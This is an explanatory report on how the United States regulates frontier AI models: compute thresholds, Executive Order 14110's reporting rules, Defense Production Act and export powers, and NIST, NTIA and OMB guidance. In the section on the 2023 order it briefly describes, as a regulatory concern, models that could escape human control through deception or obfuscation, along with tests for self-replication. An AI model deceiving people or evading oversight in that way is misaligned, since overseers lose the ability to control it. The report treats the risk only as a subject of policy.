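# How the United States regulates frontier AI models

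## Models, thresholds and legal powers: the background

The United States regulates frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, through presidential orders, agency rules, voluntary agreements and state laws. No single federal statute covers them. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with two lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, describes a growing body of state legislation alongside a series of executive orders. Since 2023, two presidents, the Commerce Department, several state legislatures and members of Congress have tried to single out the most capable models for special treatment, but they have defined that group differently.

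### General-purpose models and why governments single them out

A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Training has two main stages, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes for Meta's own models. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

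Together, the two stages produce a very long list of numbers called the model weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3, and such models are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

Much American AI law instead regulates particular uses of AI. When an employer uses software to screen job applicants, or a bank uses it to score borrowers, legislators know which decision is at stake and whom a bad one might harm, and they can put the duty on the organization making the decision. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* describes state laws of this sort on employment and healthcare. These laws can apply to simple software as well as to frontier models.

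General-purpose models fit that approach badly. The same model can draft a letter or help search a program for security holes, and its developer cannot know during training what each customer will want. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that advanced general-purpose models pose growing risks of large-scale harm to society, and that regulators have responded by imposing requirements on their providers. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has concentrated on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Rules about hiring or lending would not address risks in these areas.

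Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules on uses, rules on models and rules on the large companies that build the models. They favor rules on companies, but their proposal excludes narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims or recognizes faces. Nearly all the measures that matter for frontier models are rules on models or companies.

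### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write it as a power of ten: 10^26 is a 1 with 26 zeros after it. Many developers do not publish the figure, but anyone who knows the size of the model and the amount of training text can estimate it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation:

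C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because the Llama Team published all the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

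6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches Meta's own figure, and it is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much. The usual American threshold is 10^26, and the model used less than two-fifths of that. To reach it, Meta would have needed either 2.6 times as much text (about 41 trillion tokens) with the same number of parameters, or a little over a trillion parameters with the same text.

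Parameter count alone can understate or overstate a model's training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *UberWeb* puts its compute at 1.7 × 10^24, about a twentieth of Llama's. Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters active for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would have more than twice as many weights as Llama. If it were trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 4.7 × 10^24, an eighth of Llama's compute.

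The approximation works best for pre-training. Post-training and running the finished model for users both add operations, so a legal definition has to state which operations count.

### Five ways to draw the line

A company needs to be able to tell whether a rule covers its model. American measures have used five kinds of fact to decide which models are covered, sometimes two at once.

- Training compute. A compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a stated number. The developer can calculate the number in advance from the planned size of the model and its data. The reasoning, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) sets it out, rests on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as compute grows, so that compute can stand in for capability.
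- Tested capability. A capability threshold covers a model once tests show that it can do certain things, such as carry out advanced cyber operations. Somebody has to design the tests and run them, which requires a model that already exists. The government may also keep the tests secret.
- Standing relative to other models. The rule compares a model with a reference, for instance the best model on the market or the best one that anyone can download. Coverage then changes whenever another developer releases something better, even if nobody amends the rule.
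- Size of the developer. The rule depends on a fact about the company, usually its yearly revenue, and the company's accounts settle the question.
- Naming a product or company. The government lists what it means to cover and measures nothing. A successor model stays outside until officials add it or write the order broadly enough to include it.

According to Mondaq's summary, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

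Which criterion works best is disputed, but the criteria can also serve different purposes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is fairly easy to measure. It recommends using compute to identify models for closer scrutiny, and using other evidence to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The number also goes out of date. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported no known model above 10^26 in February 2025, more than a year after President Biden's order adopted that figure. Developers have since crossed it, according to outside estimates.

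### What each legal power can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal effect only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power in question, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a paper for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs Congress on law and policy. Orders mostly govern officials and agencies. They "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in a separate CRS paper, also titled *Executive Orders*.

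A president can tell the Commerce Department to write a rule or run tests, but needs a statute to make a company hand over information. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". No such statute supports the order, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that it puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can generally revoke them.

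The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one statute that can supply the missing power. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and its best-known provisions let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) describes the less familiar part that is relevant to AI, a power to obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, where necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The president has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce, who normally uses it to survey the health of defense-related industries. This power lets the government ask questions, but does not by itself let it license a model or block its release.

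Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), which does not list the information power among the sections exempt from expiry. As of August 2026, the powers were due to expire on September 30. The text of a stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move that date to December 11, 2026. The president signed a stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the signed act kept the extension, the powers will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts again. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend them by five years.

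Export control law binds companies directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends specified goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter of a given item. BIS can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for specified exports. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

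Export controls do not govern what Americans do with a model within the United States, and they generally do not cover material that a developer has already published, which matters for open-weight models. So far, Commerce has used these powers in AI mainly to control chips. In November 2026, the department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A week later, it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements.

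Agency guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what practice it recommends, and it does not ordinarily create new duties for the public. For example, the White House's four-page policy framework of March 2026 imposes no obligations and overrides no state law, according to the National Law Review. But a memorandum from the White House budget office can bind other federal agencies, and so affect companies that want to sell to them. The National Law Review describes expectations for AI as becoming firmer through procurement and technical standards, largely without Congress.

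A company can usually withdraw from a voluntary agreement, such as those under which CAISI tests models before release. These agreements may still have some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects them to shape, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed one.

Statutes reach furthest, because a legislature can put duties on companies directly and attach penalties, which under SB 53 run up to $1 million per violation. Congress can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump has tried to limit state law by order, telling the Attorney General in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that governors and members of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, and on Mondaq's reading the state laws remain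 enforceable until a court rules otherwise.

Congress has several bills before it, and *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes two from July 2026. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) reports that none of the frontier AI proposals had become law by late November.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
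- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which calls for reports on dual-use foundation models. President Trump revokes it on January 20, 2025.
- March to July 2024: The White House budget office and two Commerce Department agencies, NIST and NTIA, publish guidance and reports that follow from the order.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, signs its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
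- January 2025: BIS issues an export rule on model weights. In May 2025 it announces that it will rescind the rule.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026. New York's law follows in January 2027, and yearly audits under Illinois's law begin in 2028, by Tam's account.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for a classified threshold for "covered frontier models".
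- June 12, 2026: Anthropic suspends two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a federal export directive. The government lifts the restrictions on June 30, though Slaughter and May note that limits on Mythos remained for organizations outside the United States.
- July 2026: Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. On December 1 Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is reworking it.
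- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By November President Trump has formally established a Super Intelligence Force, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

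## The 2023 executive order and its reporting rule for dual-use foundation models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and most of them cover other matters, such as jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The main provisions for frontier models are in section 4.2, a few paragraphs that directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

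Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what the model can do. Section 4.2(b) sets a threshold number of computing operations, which in practice determined who had to report.

### The definition in section 3(k)

"Dual-use" is an export control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. To count as a dual-use foundation model, an AI model had to meet all of these conditions:

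- It is trained on broad data. A model trained only on chess games or chest X-rays would fall outside. The order does not explain how varied the data must be.
- It "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training, such as the next-token prediction of pre-training, the data supply their own answers and nobody has to label examples by hand. The word "generally" leaves room for models that also learn from human ratings, as almost all chatbots do.
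- It has "at least tens of billions of parameters". A model with 70 billion clearly qualifies and one with 8 billion does not, but the order gives no exact figure. Nor does it say whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones, though the verb "contains" suggests all of them.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

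The last condition matters most, and Biden's order gives three examples of models that would meet it. The first is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. The third is a model that can escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", a danger that comes from the model's own behavior and doesn't require a malicious user. The order introduces these examples with "such as by", so a model could also meet the condition by posing some other serious danger.

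Under section 3(k), a model's underlying ability counted even if the version on sale had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. The phrase about easy modification had the same effect, because anyone who holds a model's weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training.

The definition is reasonably clear about what worried the administration, but it has a serious timing problem as a trigger for a legal duty. Biden wanted companies to report training that they were still planning, and no one can test a model that does not exist yet. Even for a finished model, the company and the government might disagree about whether the help it gives a non-expert is "substantial". Section 4.2(a) gets around this by putting the duty on developers of "potential" dual-use foundation models, but the order does not define "potential".

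### The interim thresholds

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 such operations;
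- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and with network links of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines.

The model thresholds applied to "any model", with no condition about broad data, parameters or dangerous abilities, so they replaced the definition in section 3(k) while they were in effect. A developer that trained a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report it. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have met the definition if tests had found one of the dangerous abilities, but its training compute was well below the threshold.

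The rule counted arithmetic operations on both whole numbers (integers) and numbers with a decimal point (floating-point numbers). If it had counted only floating-point operations, developers could have lowered their count by switching to integers.

Neither Biden's order nor the permanent reporting rule proposed in September 2024 by BIS, the export control agency, gives a reason for choosing 10^26. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS cited a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI and wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials most likely picked a round number a little above everything then on the market, so that reporting would begin with the next generation of models and spare the existing ones. If so, 10^26 was an estimate of where the frontier was heading, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point. State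 legislatures later copied the figure into laws meant to last much longer.

The threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data is a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. These models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences and can help to design new ones. The order does not explain this number either, but specialized models are usually far smaller than chatbots, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens of sequence data would use about 1.1 × 10^23 operations and would have to be reported. It would not meet the definition in section 3(k), because it has too few parameters and probably also because its data is too narrow. "Primarily" needed a definition, since a developer could add enough ordinary text to bring the sequence data below half of the total, which would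 raise the threshold to 10^26.

### How big is the cluster?

The cluster test covers hardware, whether or not its owner is training anything. The law firm Akin, in Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), restates 10^20 operations per second as 100 exaflops. Running at full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the model threshold in less than two weeks:

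10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No real training run keeps its chips fully busy. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down. The Llama Team reported using roughly 40 percent of the theoretical maximum for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A cluster at the reporting threshold could therefore train a model at the reporting threshold in about a month.

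Translating the figure into chips is harder, because a chip can do more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, has a listed peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training at the time. At that speed, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 chips. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so half as many chips are enough. Nvidia also advertises a figure that doubles the speed again through "sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers set to zero in a regular pattern, but developers seldom train large models that way.

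| How the H100's speed is counted | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 | Days for a 10^26 run on those chips, in 16-bit at 40% use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 4.9 × 10^14 | about 202,000 | 14 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 | 58 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 | 116 |

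The number of chips needed to reach the threshold varies eightfold depending on the numerical format, which the order does not specify. The phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the fastest format, while "for training AI" supports using the format developers train with. A company with 60,000 H100s would have had to report them if operations were counted in an 8-bit format, but not in a 16-bit format. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, which is below the threshold in every row of the table.

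The model threshold, by contrast, counts each operation as one, whether it is 8-bit or 32-bit. A developer that switches to 8-bit training therefore reaches 10^26 operations sooner but does not change the total number of operations in the training run.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports, "on an ongoing basis", from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to. The reports had to cover:

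- Training. Companies had to describe any current or planned work on these models, and the physical and cyber protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training process.
- Weights. Companies had to say who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how they protected them.
- Red-team results. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Companies had to hand over the results of these tests and describe what they had done in response.

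The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on how to run the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to share any results they already had on certain subjects, including biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and whether a model could copy or spread itself. The order did not require them to run any tests, so a company that had never checked its model for help with biological weapons would have had nothing to send on that subject.

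The reporting rule for computing clusters applied to individuals and other organizations as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

### The Defense Production Act

Biden used the Defense Production Act's power to require information from companies, which was the quickest route available. The Commerce Department already held this power under a 2012 executive order, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had clearance from the White House budget office for its industry surveys. BIS could therefore send out questions without waiting for Congress or a new regulation.

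The Act's connection to AI safety is less obvious, and BIS explained it in the preamble to the September 2024 proposal. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI, and that foundation models could improve these products. It said the government therefore needs to know how many American companies are building such models, or have the hardware to do so, in case it has to encourage more development. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because an unpredictable model in military equipment could kill people, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Finally, foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and the defense industry has to prepare for that. BIS used this last reason to justify asking for the results of tests on biological weapons and self-replication.

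The argument is weaker for questions about what a model can do than for questions about companies and their equipment. These surveys normally count an industry's companies and equipment, and the Act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Asking whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen is closer to the work of a product safety regulator, and Congress has not created one for AI. An opponent could fairly object that almost any dangerous technology might fall under the Act if the government only has to show that an enemy could misuse it.

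BIS had a decent reply in the wording of the statute. Congress let the president judge "in his discretion" what information he needs, and it defined national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity". A court would have had some trouble finding a firm limit in those words. But "directly" does set some limit, and the information must still serve the enforcement or administration of the Act.

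A separate objection to the schedule is that an industry survey usually ends, whereas the order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely, which looks more like supervision. BIS answered that AI changes quickly and needs an "ongoing assessment". The Act mentions regulations as well as subpoenas, and the passage BIS quoted doesn't limit the government to asking once.

How much this matters depends on what the government does with the answers. A duty to report is less burdensome than a licensing requirement. BIS also promised confidentiality, since the Act bars publication of the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. Based on the Act's text alone, BIS seems to have had a strong case for asking about training plans and clusters and a weaker one for requesting red-team results. No court is known to have ruled on either.

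### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On September 11 it published a proposed rule that would replace the one-time survey with regular reporting, and it took comments for a month.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a covered activity or planned to within six months. For example, a notice due on April 15 would list all covered activities planned up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven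 quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. "Company" included universities and research centers. BIS also revised the interim thresholds:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
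| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No condition |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Not specified | Two operations |

Some of these changes fixed ambiguities. Ruling out sparsity removes the bottom row of the chip table, but BIS still did not name a numerical format, so 8-bit and 16-bit counts would still have differed by a factor of two. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in one step, so without the counting rule, a developer could have counted each step as a single operation and reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25. Dropping the single-data-center condition would bring in clusters spread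 over several buildings, while the faster network requirement would exclude machines with slower links.

The shift from models to training runs creates an ambiguity. BIS defined training to include both pre-training and later stages such as learning from human feedback. But suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and, some months later, 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the 10^26 threshold. If these are two runs, however, neither passes it, and BIS's proposal does not specify when to add them together.

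BIS also kept the section 3(k) definition but narrowed its role. A company would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do. BIS's follow-up questions would concern dual-use foundation models as section 3(k) defines them. A company could presumably report a run above the threshold and then answer that the resulting model posed none of the dangers listed in the definition.

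BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that complying would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that the Secretary could limit this growth by changing the thresholds.

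### Foreign customers of cloud providers

A foreign developer can rent a computing cluster from an American cloud company instead of owning one. Section 4.2(c) of the order addressed this by making the cloud company report on its customer. It relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict transactions with foreigners. On the day he signed the order, Biden told Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that he was acting under an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

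The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal published on January 29, combined Biden's instruction with an older one. In Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, President Trump had told Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers briefly, launched attacks from them and moved on before investigators could identify the hackers.

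Much of the proposal therefore concerned identity checks and had little to do with AI. A provider would need a written program for verifying foreign customers. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the provider would also have to certify the program to BIS every year and answer for the foreign companies that resold its services. Providers that followed good security practices against abuse could apply for an exemption. Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts for customers in a country that was a significant source of malicious activity, or for a particular foreign person with a record of it.

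The AI part required providers to report whenever they knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. This duty applied even if the customer was not suspected of anything. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

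Biden's order had again set an interim threshold. A model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. American developers had to report if they met either condition, but foreign cloud customers were covered only if they met both. A foreign company that used more than 10^26 operations but trained more slowly, on a cluster half the threshold size, would not have been covered. BIS proposed to replace this test with technical conditions that the Secretary would publish later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the broad definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

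Industry disliked the proposal. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports warnings that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud providers to avoid the checks, and complaints from companies that already had their own measures against abuse. Some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would not work.

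Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a middle position in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They backed the identity checks as an important step but advised BIS to hold off on AI monitoring until allied countries had agreed to similar rules. Their advice makes sense if customers can easily switch to providers in other countries. Customers plainly can for an ordinary server account, but this was much less true for a run of 10^26 operations in 2024, when, by BIS's later estimate, at most 15 American companies had passed the thresholds for models or clusters. The argument for waiting would have become stronger as other countries built large data centers.

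### Revocation and the unfinished rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for less than fifteen months. He used Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's orders. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* shows Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg) on that list.

By then BIS had collected answers to the survey of January 2024. The Act makes those answers confidential, so the public does not know which companies received the survey, what they disclosed, or whether any official acted on the answers. BIS said only that it had collected information responsive to the order. The quarterly reporting system never started, and no cloud provider ever had to report a foreign training run under the new rules, because both sets of rules were still proposals. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against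 Legal Loopholes* estimates that no known model had passed 10^26 by February 2025, so the main threshold quite possibly never applied to a finished model while the order was in force. In that case, companies would have reported on plans, clusters and models still in training.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made American dominance in AI the government's policy and required an action plan to achieve it. Section 5 directed his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify those that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind them as the law allowed. The order did not set a new threshold or define a new class of models.

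Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw a rule that an agency has proposed, and the reporting rule remained pending. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in September, still lists it among the rules at the final stage. That is weak evidence that BIS intended to finish it, because agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next. BIS could in principle have gone ahead, because its power to collect information comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation. But it no longer had a presidential instruction to use that power on AI models, and it would have had to rewrite a proposal that relied on Biden's order throughout.

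The revocation removed only part of the cloud rule's legal basis. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order, but the identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. A policy database entry, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's published highlights of the agenda do not list the rule under its original title, although they do list a separate proposal on the security of cloud computing products. No final version of either rule is known to have appeared since.

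## Agency guidance from NIST, NTIA and OMB

While BIS's reporting rule remained a proposal, other parts of the government published guidance on the same kinds of model. NIST, the standards agency, wrote guidelines for developers on preventing misuse. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, studied open-weight models. President Biden defined "frontier AI model" for the security agencies. Under President Trump, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on the language models the government buys.

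None of these documents puts a duty directly on a developer, though the OMB memorandum reaches vendors through their federal contracts.

### NIST's guidelines on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI, released a first draft of its guidelines in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), is voluntary for developers.

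NIST's guidelines use the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's 2023 order almost word for word, but without the order's compute thresholds. Each developer therefore has to judge whether its model could do any of the dangerous things in the definition. NIST says compute and parameter counts are sometimes useful heuristics, but their relationship to misuse risk is uncertain.

The guidelines deal only with deliberate misuse, so they cover less than the definition might suggest. A model that can escape human control through deception meets the definition, but NIST addresses that danger only when someone uses the model to cause harm. NIST also leaves out small specialized models, which would include most of the biological models that had a lower threshold in Biden's order.

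NIST asks developers to achieve seven objectives, and suggests 20 practices for doing so:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. It then describes who might misuse the new model, what steps they would have to take and what harm could follow. For each case it estimates the likelihood and the impact, counting only the risk that the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.
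2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer matches each dangerous capability it expects with safeguards, and budgets the time and money to build them. The plan also covers what to do if tests show that the safeguards are too weak.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. The developer works out what a thief or a malicious employee could do with the weights and sets its security accordingly. If a model is safe only as long as it stays secret, NIST advises against developing it until the risk of theft is low enough.
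4. Measure the risk. Testers can begin with cheap automated tests and move on to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should try to get the best possible performance out of the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, since an attacker might do the same. A red team also tries to get around the safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment. The developer installs safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and limits or delays the release if that risk is too high. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a release.
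6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The developer watches for misuse, prepares for incidents and gives people a way to report problems. It also promises not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith, and pays rewards for flaws they find.
7. Disclose risk management practices. The developer publishes regular transparency reports, shares its methods with other companies and reports incidents of misuse.

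Biden's order asked for reports on models that nobody could test yet, and using proxy models is a practical way to address that problem. Proxies work well only when the new model resembles its predecessors, so they are a poor guide when abilities jump. NIST lists predicting capabilities among the main challenges and advises testing more often during development when a forecast is uncertain.

A more serious weakness is that, in the fifth objective, NIST leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could get the same test results, make opposite decisions about release, and both truthfully claim to have followed the guidelines.

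NIST made several changes in response to comments on the first draft. According to FR Tracker, a website that reproduces Federal Register notices, NIST added two appendices that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes more detail on timelines and expanded advice for other companies in the supply chain. For example, NIST now suggests that cloud providers help protect model weights and that app stores use their terms of service to discourage misuse.

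SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, complained that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike and called for measurements that no one knew how to make. It wanted NIST to label such practices "aspirational". NIST acknowledges in a footnote to the second draft that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives with current science, but it does not label individual practices.

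The January 2025 draft is the latest known version. NIST (2025) took comments on it until March 15, 2025, even though Trump had revoked Biden's order five days after the draft came out. A March 2026 note on Werner's (2024) article, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the guidelines as an active initiative, but only "as of August 14, 2025", so it is weak evidence that NIST still plans to finish them.

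The draft also rests on less authority than it once did. NIST cited the National AI Initiative Act, Biden's order and a national security memorandum of October 2024. Trump has since revoked or replaced the order and the memorandum. The Act still allows NIST to publish voluntary advice, but no presidential directive now requires the agency to finish the draft.

### Open weights and marginal risk

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up several safeguards that NIST recommends. It cannot suspend a user who runs the model on a private computer or recall copies of the weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 30, 2024) addressed whether the government should therefore restrict publication.

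NTIA also used the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's order, but its report dealt mainly with models whose weights were widely available, not closed models with the same abilities.

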